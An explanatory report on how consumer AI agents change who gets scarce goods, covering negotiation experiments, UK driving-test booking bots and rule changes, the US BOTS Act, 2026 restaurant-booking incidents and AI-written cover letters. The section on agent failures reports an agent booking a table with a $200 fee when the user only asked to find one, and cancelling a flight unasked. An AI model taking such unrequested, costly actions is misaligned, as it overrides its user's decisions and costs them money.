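Project Deal seems to contradict this. Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, which had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold or on what they paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because their asking prices were about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking price, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer significant.

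The two results can be reconciled. Claude briefly interviewed Anthropic's participants, which may have evened out differences in their skill, whereas Imas and colleagues' participants had to write a whole strategy themselves. Anthropic also tested only one feature of the instructions, their aggressiveness. The higher asking prices did bring in more money, so what a user asked for mattered even though tone did not.

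A different skill would be useful for booking a clinic appointment. A user might need to tell her agent which dates she can accept and whether it may book without asking her. If she forgets to say that any doctor will do, the agent may pass over the only free slot.

### How the first offer wins without a queue

A market can reward speed even if no rule allocates goods by speed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others answer for restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays the one it chooses. The larger market had 100 synthetic customers and 300 synthetic businesses, the smaller one had 33 and 99, and the researchers ran every experiment five times.

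The models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and smaller open-source models. A customer gained only if her purchase included every item and amenity she had asked for. Her gain was then the order's value to her minus its price, so her agent had good reason to compare offers.

Depending on the model and the type of business, the agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. The agents rarely chose the third proposal, and Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. The advantage was smaller in one of their own results, where GPT-4.1 hired contractors and chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

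The order in which businesses appeared in the search results mattered much less than the timing of the offers. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of their position in the list.

When an agent takes the first of several equally good offers, its customer loses nothing, but a business that answers second loses the sale and so has a reason to invest in faster replies instead of better food. The customer loses too if a better offer would have arrived a moment later. Bansal and colleagues suspect that taking the first offer is partly why most models did worse when the search gave them more options. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Sonnet 4.

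In this simulation, businesses raced for customers, and no customer could take a table from another. Suppose instead that a fan lets an agent sell her one spare concert ticket at face value, and twenty buyers' agents write to it. If the seller's agent also accepts the first satisfactory offer, the fastest buyer gets the ticket, even though the fan never asked for that. The experiment did not test this case, but it makes the outcome plausible.

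### Why a bargain differs from a queue

Bargaining divides a surplus, so somebody whose agent bargains badly over the Camry may gain $1,000 instead of $2,000, and if the talks fail she can still buy from the dealer. In a queue, a small difference between agents can decide whether someone gets in at all.

In the clinic example, forty patients with agents compete for ten appointments. Twenty of the agents are strong and take four to six seconds to book, and the other twenty are weak and take five to seven, with every time in each range equally likely. After five seconds, about ten strong agents have finished and no weak agent has. On average, strong agents get about 9.6 of the ten appointments. An average difference of one second therefore gives their users a 48% chance each, compared with 2% for users of weak agents. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a weak agent cost the buyer about 2% of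 the price, but the buyer still got the product.

The best negotiator may not be the fastest at booking. Small models usually respond faster than large ones, and persuasion is of little use on a booking form. Haiku might therefore beat Opus at 8 a.m. if it could complete the form reliably. If the clinic's page were confusing, Opus might win by making fewer mistakes.

### Whether the gap shrinks as weaker models improve

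The most direct evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger versions generally got better deals, whether buying or selling. Against DeepSeek-R1, moving from the 7-billion to the 14-billion version cut the buyer's loss from 2.09% to 1.10%, but the seller's only from 7.62% to 6.94%.

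So a weaker model can catch up with an opponent that stays the same. In a real market the stronger models improve too, and this comparison can't show whether the weaker or stronger models will improve faster. Project Deal, Magentic Marketplace, and Zhu and colleagues all tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures may not describe the agents on sale in late 2026.

The gap between stronger and weaker models also depends on the difficulty of the task. In Magentic Marketplace, two small open-source models came close to the commercial ones when the platform gave them the three best-matching businesses, but fell further behind when they had to search for themselves. Better models may do less to reduce differences between users. Imas and colleagues report that using them made "not much of a difference".

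At the clinic, the benefit of a smaller speed gap depends on how much booking times vary. If the weak agents were only a tenth of a second slower on average, with the same two-second spread, they would get about 4.5 of the ten appointments. Their users' chance of getting one would rise from 2% to about 22.5%, compared with 27.5% for users of strong agents. But if booking times didn't vary at all, the strong agents would get all ten appointments, even with a lead of only a tenth of a second.

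## What ticket, driving-test and appointment bots have done

Ticket and appointment bots provide the longest real-world record of how automation affects access to scarce goods. Resellers used most of these bots, and they wanted many tickets or appointments to sell rather than one to use. So only part of the record applies to an AI agent that books for its own user.

### How British driving tests became a resale market

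The government's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs practical driving tests in England, Scotland and Wales, and charges £62 for a weekday test. The fee hasn't changed since 2009, although a test now costs the agency about £86 to provide, according to *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (December 2025) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

After the pandemic, demand for driving tests outgrew supply. DVSA estimates that it lost 1.1 million tests in 2020–21. Learners must pass a theory test before they can book a driving test, and there were 43% more theory passes in 2024–25 than in 2019–20. The official waiting time rose from about five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025. By then, the wait at 70% of permanent test centres had reached 24 weeks, the furthest ahead that learners can book.

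DVSA allocates driving tests first come, first served. It releases a new week of appointments at 6 a.m. every Monday, for dates 24 weeks away, which favours whoever books fastest. Earlier appointments can appear at any time, when somebody cancels or moves a test or DVSA finds more examiner time, so checking often improves the chance of getting one. Most centres have no waiting list, and the agency can't notify learners when a slot opens, according to DVSA's *Driving test appointments*.

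Two kinds of business developed around this system. Cancellation checkers used bots to watch for earlier slots, then alerted the learner or tried to move her test to one. Resellers booked slots themselves and sold them at a higher price.

Each learner's licence number could hold only one booking, but DVSA didn't check that the person using the number was its owner. A reseller could hold a good slot under one learner's number until a customer appeared. The customer booked any test she could find, and the reseller then swapped the names on the two bookings. In Hakimov and colleagues' model, the reseller has to cancel a slot and rebook it before anyone else does. British resellers didn't have to risk losing the slot this way, because the booking system let them exchange the names directly.

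Some learners had more than 100 driving-test swaps in their name. Across the country, swaps rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024, or 17% of all tests. Instructors also used swaps to put forward whichever pupil was readiest, so not all of these were resales.

The £62 test fee did little to discourage hoarding, because a reseller who found no buyer could get it back. DVSA refunds the fee in full if the learner cancels far enough ahead (now ten working days).

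Some learners paid as much as £500 for a test. In a DVSA call for evidence in December 2024, 31% of the 21,656 people who answered a question about resellers said they had used one. These people were not a representative sample of learners, because they had chosen to respond and included instructors, parents and some of the booking businesses.

Bots also made the site harder for everyone else to use. Requests passing through its bot protection rose from about 10 million a day in September 2024 to about 50 million a year later, and the booking system, which was almost 18 years old, became unstable at peak times. Bot developers defeated one important new defence within a day. The National Audit Office adds that DVSA couldn't tell bots' bookings from people's, so it couldn't work out how much of the demand was real.

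People without bots changed their behaviour too. Some learners booked a test before their first lesson because they didn't expect to find a slot once they were ready. Others took any free slot in the country and hoped to move it closer to home. In September 2025, learners with a test booked at Inverness had home addresses an average of 133 kilometres away, though a few may have been students living there temporarily. Each placeholder booking kept a slot from someone who wanted to take the test in Inverness.

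### The rules of March, May and June 2026

DVSA changed the rules in three steps, which the official guidance, *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*, sets out:

| From | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Up to six changes per booking | Two changes |
| 12 May | The learner or an instructor could book and manage a test | Only the learner can |
| 9 June | A learner could move a test to any centre | Only to the three nearest centres, or back to the first one |

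Each rule makes a different part of the trade harder. A swap counts as one of the two changes, so a reseller can no longer transfer a slot many times. The May rule closed off instructors' accounts, which could hold many bookings under different licence numbers. And a learner in London gains nothing by booking in Inverness if she can't move the test to London.

Since 12 May it has been illegal to book a driving test for someone else, and changing or swapping one for them breaks the site's terms, according to DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026). A friend or relative may still help, but only with the learner present.

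DVSA's terms now also ban bots and automated searching. In an early round of enforcement, the agency suspended online access for 1,178 licence numbers and reported apps to Apple and Google, according to its *New driving test booking rules*. A later update, *Taking stronger action against those breaking the rules*, puts the total at 4,034 suspensions and 450 cancelled tests. DVSA traced the cancelled tests through payment cards used for many different learners.

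Some of the suspended learners may have been searching by hand rather than using bots. The Driving Instructors Association, a trade body, has received complaints that genuine learners lost online access for 12 months after searching frantically for cancellations, according to Theory Test Pro's *Locked out*. Outsiders can't easily check these complaints because DVSA hasn't published how much activity triggers a suspension. According to DVSA's *Driving test booking*, suspended learners can ask for a review and can still book by phone, but only on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m.

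Even learners who follow the rules have to guess how often they may check for earlier driving-test slots. DVSA tells instructors that checking regularly "can make a real difference", yet tells learners not to search repeatedly over a short period. The booking system still favours people who keep checking, but now only if they do it by hand.

### Whether the rules or the extra tests shortened the wait

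The official waiting time for a driving test fell below 20 weeks in October 2026, according to *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* (Jervis, 2026). This figure is the number of weeks until at least 10% of a week's appointments are still free, not the time a typical learner waits. If DVSA let people book only 18 weeks ahead, as it did before the pandemic, the figure could never exceed 18.

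In June, DVSA also began to publish the median time between booking and taking a test. According to DVSA's *Giving you a clearer picture of driving test waiting times* (2026), the official figure for Bradford Thornbury in May was 15.5 weeks, but half of the learners who took a test there had waited less than 4.9 weeks. At Pinner, in London, the official figure was 24 weeks and the median was 23.

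Nationally, the two measures moved in opposite directions after the rules changed. The March and July figures come from DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026):

| Measure | March 2026 | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks until 10% of appointments are free | 22.1 | 21.8 | 20.7 |
| Median wait in weeks | 9.0 | 9.7 | 11.1 |
| Share of appointments still free | 7.7% | 9.3% | 11.8% |

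By October the median had fallen to 10.3 weeks, still higher than in March. DVSA says it expected a rise because the new rules closed down unofficial ways of finding earlier tests.

This could happen without anyone losing a test. For example, three learners might book in weeks 0, 6 and 12, with one test available in each of weeks 12, 18 and 24. If they take the tests in the order they booked, each waits 12 weeks. If the second and third learners use a cancellation checker to move up, they wait 6 weeks each and the first waits 24. The average wait is 12 weeks in both cases, but the median wait is 6 weeks with the checker and 12 without it.

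A higher median could therefore mean that waits have become more equal rather than longer. It could also mean that people who search by hand find cancelled slots later, or miss them. DVSA can't tell how many cancelled slots somebody else rebooks, so its figures don't show which explanation is right.

Meanwhile, the agency conducted about 2.16 million tests in a year, up 16% from 1.86 million the year before, according to Cars.ru's *Срок ожидания экзамена по вождению наконец сократился до менее чем 20 недель*. In July 2026 it held 197,295, more than in any earlier month, and it had 157 more full-time-equivalent examiners than a year earlier. The increase began before the new rules, as tests had already risen by 8.6% in the year to March 2026.

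These extra tests alone might explain the better availability. In September 2025, 32,660 free slots made up 5% of the 24-week booking window, which implies about 650,000 total slots. If the window was about the same size in 2026, the rise in the share of free slots from 7.7% to 11.8% amounts to about 27,000 more free slots. From April to July 2026, DVSA held over 120,000 more tests than in the same months of 2025.

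That doesn't prove the rules had no effect, because demand may also have grown and absorbed many of the extra tests. DVSA credits both the rules and the additional examiners but doesn't say how much each contributed. It also applied each rule across Great Britain on a single day, so there were no centres still under the old rules for comparison.

The Driving Instructors Association has called changes to the booking system "a red herring", according to Auto Express' *Driving test booking rules shake-up* (2026). The association argues that DVSA doesn't provide enough tests, mainly because it has too few examiners, and that the agency should pay and train them better. It also said that third-party sites were offering to help with swaps for a fee on the first day of the March rules.

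Instructors lost the right to book for their pupils, so the association isn't neutral. But the National Audit Office's figures support its main point. In September 2025, DVSA had only 83 more examiners than in February 2021, although it wanted 400 more. About 14% of examiners left in 2024–25, twice the civil service rate, and most recruitment campaigns filled fewer than half of their posts.

Booking rules mainly affect who gets a test and at what price, while the number of tests depends on examiners. DVSA says in *New driving test booking service* (2026) that the booking platform it is building "will not create more tests" either. The rules could still be worth having, because a learner who pays £62 instead of £500 is better off even if she waits just as long.

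### Ticket bots and the BOTS Act

The United States has tried to protect ticket sellers' limits without banning people from buying event tickets for others. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 prohibits circumventing the technical controls that a ticket site uses to enforce its purchase limits or order of sale. It also prohibits selling tickets obtained this way if the person selling them took part in the circumvention or should have known about it. The Act doesn't stop a fan from reselling a ticket she bought within the limit.

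The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, rarely used the Act at first. Its first case under the Act, in 2021, concerned three groups of sellers who had resold tickets for an estimated $26.1 million. The proposed settlement included $31.6 million in fines, but the groups had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest, according to The Verge Today's *Ftc ticket scalping bots act first fine*. The $3.7 million was about 14% of their resale revenue. A reseller who expected a similar penalty, and thought a case unlikely, would have had little reason to stop.

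The FTC brought the second case in August 2025, accusing Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland, of evading purchase limits for events including Taylor Swift's Eras Tour and reselling the tickets for millions of dollars. The broker says it didn't use automated software, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller for Evading Taylor Swift’s Eras Tour Ticket Limits* (2025). The National Consumers League welcomed the suit and noted that it came nearly a decade after the Act.

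Much of the dispute is about whether that matters. The company argues that, under the FTC's reading, anyone who uses more than one account could be breaking federal law, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics*. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the FTC's case. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al* summarises the ruling as "Law Not Just About Bots". The judge also let a constitutional challenge continue, and in May the FTC asked him to reconsider that.

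In another case, the Georgia broker Elite Events agreed in 2026 to pay $300,000 to settle allegations that it used automated software and fake accounts to buy tickets for thousands of events, according to Interspace Music's *Ticket Broker Elite Events Settles FTC BOTS Act Allegations for $300,000*.

If the Act covers evasion by any method, whether an AI agent violates it depends on how the agent gets the tickets. An agent that buys two tickets through its user's own account, under a limit of four, does nothing like what the FTC has alleged in these cases, however fast it is. An agent that opens three extra accounts to get around the limit does something like what the FTC has alleged, even if its user wants to take a large group of friends and doesn't intend to resell any tickets. An agent that defeats a technical control on the order of sale could also fall under the Act, even if it buys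 only one ticket.

### Government appointments and restaurant tables

Many public appointments are free, so hoarding them costs even less than hoarding driving tests. Besides the visa appointments at German consulates, people have resold residence-permit appointments at French prefectures, and bots have taken government appointments in Israel. A foreigner who can't renew her permit in time may lose the right to work, so she may pay a high price for an appointment the state offers for free.

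Restaurant bookings are usually free too, so a reseller who can't sell one may lose nothing. If he doesn't cancel in time, the restaurant loses a meal's income. With an unsold concert ticket, the reseller bears the loss because he has already paid the band for the seat.

New York State has responded with a law against selling restaurant reservations without the restaurant's permission, whereas DVSA bans automated searching and the BOTS Act protects purchase limits. A diner whose agent books a table for her own dinner isn't reselling anything, but a learner whose agent searches for her own driving test breaks DVSA's terms.

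### What carries over to an agent with one user

An agent acting for one person wouldn't hoard on a reseller's scale. A learner needs only one driving test, and her licence number can hold only one booking. But the learners who booked in Inverness also wanted only one test each, and they still took slots from local people. Where no licence number limits bookings, an agent could hold tables at three restaurants until its user decides where to eat. If a hundred diners did this, they would hold 300 tables and use 100.

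The mark-up mostly disappears as well, since the user pays the official price. She may have to pay for the agent, but a $20 monthly subscription costs far less than some British learners paid a reseller.

Agents could reduce no-shows by cancelling promptly when users' plans change, or increase them by making bookings that users forget. In Britain, learners failed to attend 52,054 driving tests in 2024–25, about 3% of the total. The National Audit Office doesn't say how many of those bookings had passed through a reseller, so the figures can't show how much resellers contributed to the problem. More tests, 73,621, were lost because examiners were sick.

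The cancellation checker is a closer precedent for a personal agent than the reseller, because it served a learner who wanted one test for herself and kept no stock of slots to sell. Even so, in the example with three learners, the two who used a checker each waited six weeks less, and the one who didn't waited twelve weeks longer. The same would happen if those two used AI agents instead.

AI agents would also put load on the booking site, as bots have. DVSA's site is open for 17 hours and 40 minutes a day, so an agent that checked it every ten seconds would send at least 6,360 requests daily. Fewer than 8,000 such agents would match the 50 million daily requests of September 2025. In October 2025, DVSA estimated that 680,000 people held a valid theory certificate and had no driving test booked.

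## What consumer AI agents did to bookings and sales in 2026

Nobody has yet measured how often people with AI agents get scarce goods ahead of people without them. Most of the evidence from 2026 consists of incidents, which show that something happened at least once, and tests that journalists ran only a few times. Companies have also measured some outcomes across many cases, but they counted failures and orders rather than who got scarce goods.

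### The Resy case

4 Charles Prime Rib is a steakhouse in Manhattan that takes bookings through Resy, a restaurant reservation app. Its tables are among the hardest to get in New York. In August or September 2026 (accounts differ), a venture investor sent Instinct a text message asking it to get him one. CNN reported the case on 23 September. The agent had contacted Resy "hundreds of times every hour of the day", in the words quoted by Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*

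Ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם* (2026) puts the figure at about 200 requests an hour, or one every 18 seconds. When new tables were released, the agent checked every 0.4 seconds, equivalent to 9,000 checks an hour. A person reloading the page by hand might manage one check every few seconds for a short time.

Resy deactivated the investor's account. He found out only when he tried to book a meal with his parents. Resy later restored the account but said it didn't allow outside bots, although Resy lets diners book through ChatGPT.

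This incident shows that a short text message can start the kind of polling that once required a reseller's script, but not that the polling works. Ynet reported that the investor didn't get a table and had his account blocked, so for a while he had less access to New York restaurants than someone without an agent.

Sources at Resy told the Guardian that they have had to block many accounts that bots were using to book tables at 4 Charles Prime Rib, according to The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов*. This suggests that some bots got tables there, but the sources gave no number, and resellers may have run some of the bots.

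Jackson supposes that searching this intensively would require a premium subscription, but Instinct was free. The investor instead had an invitation, at a time when few people could get one. According to CzechCrunch's *Je mu 23, dělá pro něj jen 14 lidí*, the company had at first offered the agent only to selected Silicon Valley investors.

Investors have also made the boldest claims for Instinct. Sarah Guo wrote on X in August that it had successfully handled Michelin restaurant bookings, marathon entries and campsite reservations, according to Forbes BiH's *Investitori su poludjeli za ovim AI asistentom*. A partner at her firm, Conviction, led one of Instinct's first funding rounds, so she has an interest in its success. She listed no failed attempts, and some of the bookings may not have been scarce, since even a Michelin restaurant can have free tables on a quiet night.

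### What two journalists' tests can show

The New York Times columnist who compared Muse and dots in October also gave both agents a harder task, booking a table at a restaurant with 12 seats. Both failed repeatedly before dots succeeded. At the time, dots cost $100 a month and Muse was free, but the result doesn't establish that dots succeeded because of the higher price.

One success is too little evidence for that. If the two agents were equally good and one of them eventually got a table, dots had a 50% chance of being the one. To rule out luck by the usual statistical test, dots would have had to come first at all of six restaurants. At a restaurant this small, success may also depend on whether somebody cancels while the agent is looking. The booking test also can't show the access gap, because nobody was trying to book the same tables by hand.

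The repeated failures show that neither agent could get a very scarce table on demand, even for a user paying $100 a month.

Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, describes trying to book a table by hand at Julius' Castle in San Francisco. He started at noon on the day the restaurant released its reservations on OpenTable, another booking platform. Every slot he chose was no longer available, and a month of tables was gone in about 90 seconds.

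Barmann doubts that people did all this by clicking and typing. He may be right, but the speed alone doesn't prove it. If the restaurant released 1,000 bookings and 1,000 keen diners were waiting at noon, they could have taken every table by hand within 90 seconds. Even if software took most of the tables, Barmann couldn't tell whether it belonged to resellers or to people who wanted to eat there. OpenTable could check this more easily by comparing how quickly the successful accounts completed their bookings and how many later cancelled.

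### One-off goods on The RealReal

The Verge found that AI agents could harm human shoppers by exploiting a feature of The RealReal, an online marketplace for used luxury goods. Unlike a diner, who can try for another table next week, a shopper who misses a particular second-hand handbag may never see it again.

A journalist found that agents could do this, but the finding doesn't show how many shoppers have lost something because of it. It does show that the problem extends beyond booking pages. A shop may add a feature to help people who browse a few items at a time, without considering a shopper whose software can use it constantly.

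### London restaurants and the telephone

Meta launched Muse in Britain in late November 2026. That week, the Guardian reported that some London restaurateurs were going back to phone bookings to keep AI agents from taking their tables.

One of them, Dave Strauss, had already found that agents also book by phone. He co-owns Bouchon Racine, a French restaurant that had recently been named the best in the UK, and answers the booking line himself from 11 a.m. every day. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one caller sounded like a person, but something seemed slightly wrong, so Strauss asked whether it was a bot. It replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process." Strauss told it never to call again.

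It isn't clear which company's agent made the call. It may have been Muse, but Instinct can phone businesses and make bookings for its users, according to Globes.

Jeremy King, who owns Simpson's in the Strand and two other London restaurants, said he was taking a more "analogue" approach. Diners will find it much easier to get a table at one of his restaurants if they call, according to Infostart's *Máris kiborították a randalírozó AI-ügynökök az éttermeseket* (2026).

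These are the experiences and plans of a few owners, and nobody has counted how many restaurants have changed their booking system. Taking bookings by phone does limit agents, because no caller can check a line every 0.4 seconds and the person who answers can ask a question or refuse a booking. But an agent can still redial from 11 a.m. until it gets through, which a bus driver on shift can't do. If many diners had such agents, a popular restaurant's line could be busy all morning.

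Access to good tables was unequal before AI agents too. Infostart also quotes Kimberley Coke, whom celebrities pay to get them good tables through her contacts at restaurants. She fears that a flood of AI requests will cause chaos, and warns that restaurants won't know who is coming or whether they will turn up. She also has a business to protect, because a free AI agent that could reliably get those tables would compete with her.

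Other diners already pay for services that offer less personal help. Ynet reports that a service called Spot charges between $15 and $50 a month to help people get tables that are hard to book, and that company plans at Dorsia, a similar service, can cost thousands of dollars a year. A free agent that worked well could narrow the gap between these customers and everyone else, but it could also put people who book by hand at a greater disadvantage to its users.

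### How often agents fail

An agent can also book or cancel something when its user has only asked about it. The investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find restaurants with available tables for dinner. It booked one instead, and he ended up with a $200 fee, according to International Business Times' *AI Assistant Startup Instinct Rockets to $2.5 Billion Valuation in Weeks*. Instinct also cancelled a user's flight while the user was still asking about it, according to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026).

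When a good is scarce, such a mistake also hurts other people, because nobody else can book the unwanted table until the agent or its user cancels it. According to Barmann, Amanda Signorelli, a co-owner of the New York restaurant Golden Steer, finds that customers cancel AI bookings more often than any others and that these bookings contain the most mistakes, such as a table for five booked for a party of two. She gave no figures. People are unreliable too. In OpenTable research cited by Ynet, about 28% of Americans admitted missing at least one reservation in the past year without cancelling it.

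Agents often fail to complete a task. In a test by the payments company Visa, about 43% of runs failed. The test covered only Visa's tasks, so the rate could be very different on a restaurant's booking page.

The websites cause some of these failures. In October, users of Muse, dots, Instinct and xAI's Grok said their agents could no longer complete tasks on sites where they had worked before, including Amtrak's, according to Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026). Some companies had banned agents, while others blocked them by accident with defences against fraudsters and older bots. Several users had trouble paying even at Walmart, which had made a deal with Meta to let Muse shop there. A stronger model won't necessarily help if the site rejects the agent before it reaches the form.

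How much a 43% failure rate matters depends on how many chances the agent gets. Suppose the agent is fast enough to get a table whenever it completes the booking. If a restaurant releases all its tables at noon and the agent gets one try, its user has a 57% chance. If three tables come free at different times over a week and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one rises to 92%. But attempts are not always independent, because an agent that a site's defences block on Monday will probably fail on Thursday too.

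### How few orders agents place

Uber counted 500 orders and four rides placed by agents in a week of 320 million trips and deliveries, or fewer than two per million. If agents were as rare on restaurant sites, they would hardly affect anyone's chance of getting a table.

AI agents are probably more common in booking hard-to-get restaurant tables than in ordering rides. Someone who wants a ride can usually get one in a few taps, so an agent adds little. A diner who has failed to get a table for weeks has much more reason to try an agent.

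Uber's count could also be too low if it missed agents that use the service exactly as their owners would. Instinct, for example, doesn't identify itself to websites, according to Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent*. Fingerprint sells bot-detection software, so it benefits if businesses worry about undetected agents.

Other figures suggest faster growth. The research firm Apptopia, cited by Globes, estimated that Muse had about 2.8 million installations in its first 12 days. Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, told a podcast that purchases and bookings made through his agent were approaching $1 billion a year, about half of them for travel. However, installations don't measure bookings, and Shinn's figure is his own company's claim. Neither figure shows how many purchases or bookings were for scarce goods.

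A few agents could still greatly affect who gets a table at a small restaurant. If a 12-seat restaurant has two cancellations a week, two diners with reliable agents could take both without noticeably changing Uber's figures.

### How a slow agent can win by watching

One flight search took an agent 21 minutes, longer than many people would need to do it themselves. Even an agent this slow could reduce other people's chances of getting a cancelled restaurant table, because it can be much better than a person at noticing that the table is free while being much worse at completing the booking.

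Suppose a table comes free at a random moment. Anna checks the page every half hour and needs 20 seconds to book. Ben's agent checks every 18 seconds, as Instinct reportedly did, but needs three minutes to complete the form. On average, Anna notices the table after 15 minutes and Ben's agent after nine seconds, so the agent gets the table about 91% of the time despite being slower to fill in the form.

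If 20 people like Anna are checking at different times, one of them is much more likely to look during the agent's three minutes. The table gives the chances for agents that check equally often but take different amounts of time to book:

| Agent's time to book | Agent's chance against one person | Agent's chance against 20 people | Chance of each of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 99.5% | 91% | 0.5% |
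| 3 minutes | 91% | 14% | 4% |
| 21 minutes | 31% | about 0% | 5% |

At a popular restaurant, someone else usually books the table before the three-minute agent does. Ben still has more than three times the chance of any one of the 20 people, and he doesn't have to look at the page. If the site holds a table for whoever selects it first, the time it takes to fill in the form hardly matters, and his chance is close to the one in the top row.

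How often an agent checks for cancellations can matter more than how well it handles the booking form. An agent that booked in 20 seconds but checked every three hours would beat Anna about 8% of the time. Claude Duet checks connected accounts only every few hours, so it could have the same problem. Two agents built on the same model could therefore give their users very different chances of getting a table that someone else cancelled.

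A scheduled release is different because everyone knows when to look. If Anna reloads the page every two seconds around noon, she sees the new tables after one second on average. An agent that checks every 0.4 seconds sees them after 0.2 seconds. Its lead of 0.8 seconds doesn't help if it then needs three minutes to fill in a form that she completes in 20 seconds. At Julius' Castle, where the tables lasted about 90 seconds, that agent would not have got one.

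Instinct probably used a short script for the 0.4-second checks, because a large AI model usually needs longer than that to read a page and decide what to do. An agent that could also write a script to complete the booking would be about as fast as a reseller's bot, and its user would still only have to send a text message.

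## Jobs and rented homes, where applicants are selected

The clinic's booking page gives an appointment to any patient whose valid request arrives in time, but an employer with two hundred applications reads at least some of them and chooses the person who seems most suitable. An agent can still help an applicant by spotting the vacancy early, applying to many employers or writing a more convincing letter. But the employer, unlike a booking page, can adapt, for example by no longer relying on letters if they all become convincing.

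Economists call a cover letter a signal when an employer uses it to judge something she can't observe, such as ability. In 1973 Michael Spence showed that a signal works if able people can produce it more easily than others can, so that the others don't find it worth copying. A careful letter used to take an evening, but someone who knew the work could write one more easily and had a better chance of getting the job. An agent that writes the same letter in seconds for anybody removes most of the difference in effort.

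### What a writing checker did for job seekers

Help with writing can get people hired. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment with 480,948 people who joined a large online labour market in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT. A random half got software that underlined mistakes in their profiles, which serve as CVs, and suggested corrections, but didn't write the text for them.

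About 3% of the people without the software found work in their first month. The rate was 8% higher among those who had it, or about one more hire per 400 people. Those with the software sent no more applications and asked for no higher wages, so the better writing probably explains the difference. Spelling improved mainly among the weakest spellers, and more among people from countries where English isn't the native language.

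Employers didn't seem to regret these hires. They rated workers who had used the software 8.84 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.835 for the others. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clearer writing helped employers see applicants' abilities and didn't hide their weaknesses.

The experiment doesn't show how many of the extra hires took jobs that other applicants would have got. Suppose 10,000 people have the software, 10,000 don't, and employers would otherwise have hired 300 from each group. If the software only shifts 12 jobs from the group without it to the group with it, employers hire 312 people with the software and 288 without it. That is also an access gap of about 8%, although the total number of jobs hasn't changed. van Inwegen and colleagues couldn't measure this effect but expected it to be small, because newcomers on the platform compete with established workers as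 well as with each other.

### What happened when members could pay for a tailored letter

On 19 April 2023, the job platform Freelancer.com introduced a tool that drafts a cover letter from the job advertisement with one click. Only members on more expensive plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing.

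| Membership | Monthly price | Bids allowed per month | AI letter tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 6 | No |
| Basic | $4.99 | 50 | No |
| Plus | $8.95 | 100 | Yes |

To estimate the tool's effect, the researchers compared how results changed for 3,853 workers with access and 14,395 without it. Letters by workers with access came to match the job advertisement more closely, and those who had previously written the most generic letters improved most. The chance of a callback, meaning that the employer starts a private conversation with the applicant, rose by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.37%. But this estimate disappears if the two groups were already following slightly different trends before the launch, and Cui and colleagues call it only suggestive.

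Being allowed to send more applications may have helped applicants much more than the letters did. At a callback rate of 7%, six applications a month bring 0.4 callbacks on average, and 100 bring seven. Even if the estimate for the letter tool is correct, the tool adds only about a third of a callback to those seven.

After the launch, employers gave tailored letters less weight. Before it, a letter one standard deviation more tailored was associated with a callback rate about half a percentage point higher. Afterwards, the difference was about a quarter of a point, and the association with job offers disappeared. The change began within a month and was larger among employers who had hired on the platform before.

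Applicants who wrote their own letters lost out as well. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool, but it also weakened by 36% for letters written without it. Someone who had never used the tool, and perhaps couldn't afford it, therefore got less in return for a good letter because other people had it. (GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, so general-purpose chatbots may account for part of the change. No unaffected market was available for comparison.)

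### When every applicant has an agent

An example shows how an early advantage can turn into a loss for the best applicants. An employer has 100 applicants, 20 of them well suited to the job, and will interview ten. All 20 well-suited applicants and 20 of the other 80 send tailored letters. The employer picks ten of these 40 at random, so each has a 25% chance of an interview.

If one of the remaining 60 applicants now gets an agent, that applicant's chance rises from zero to 24%, and the chances of everyone else with a good letter barely fall. But once all 100 applicants have agents, all the letters are good and the employer is effectively choosing at random. The employer might turn to referrals instead. Suppose ten applicants know somebody at the company, and four of those ten are well suited.

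| Situation | Average chance, well suited | Average chance, others | Well suited among the ten interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an agent | 25% | about 6% | 5 |
| Everybody has an agent | 10% | 10% | 2 |
| Employer interviews only people with referrals | 20% | 7.5% | 4 |

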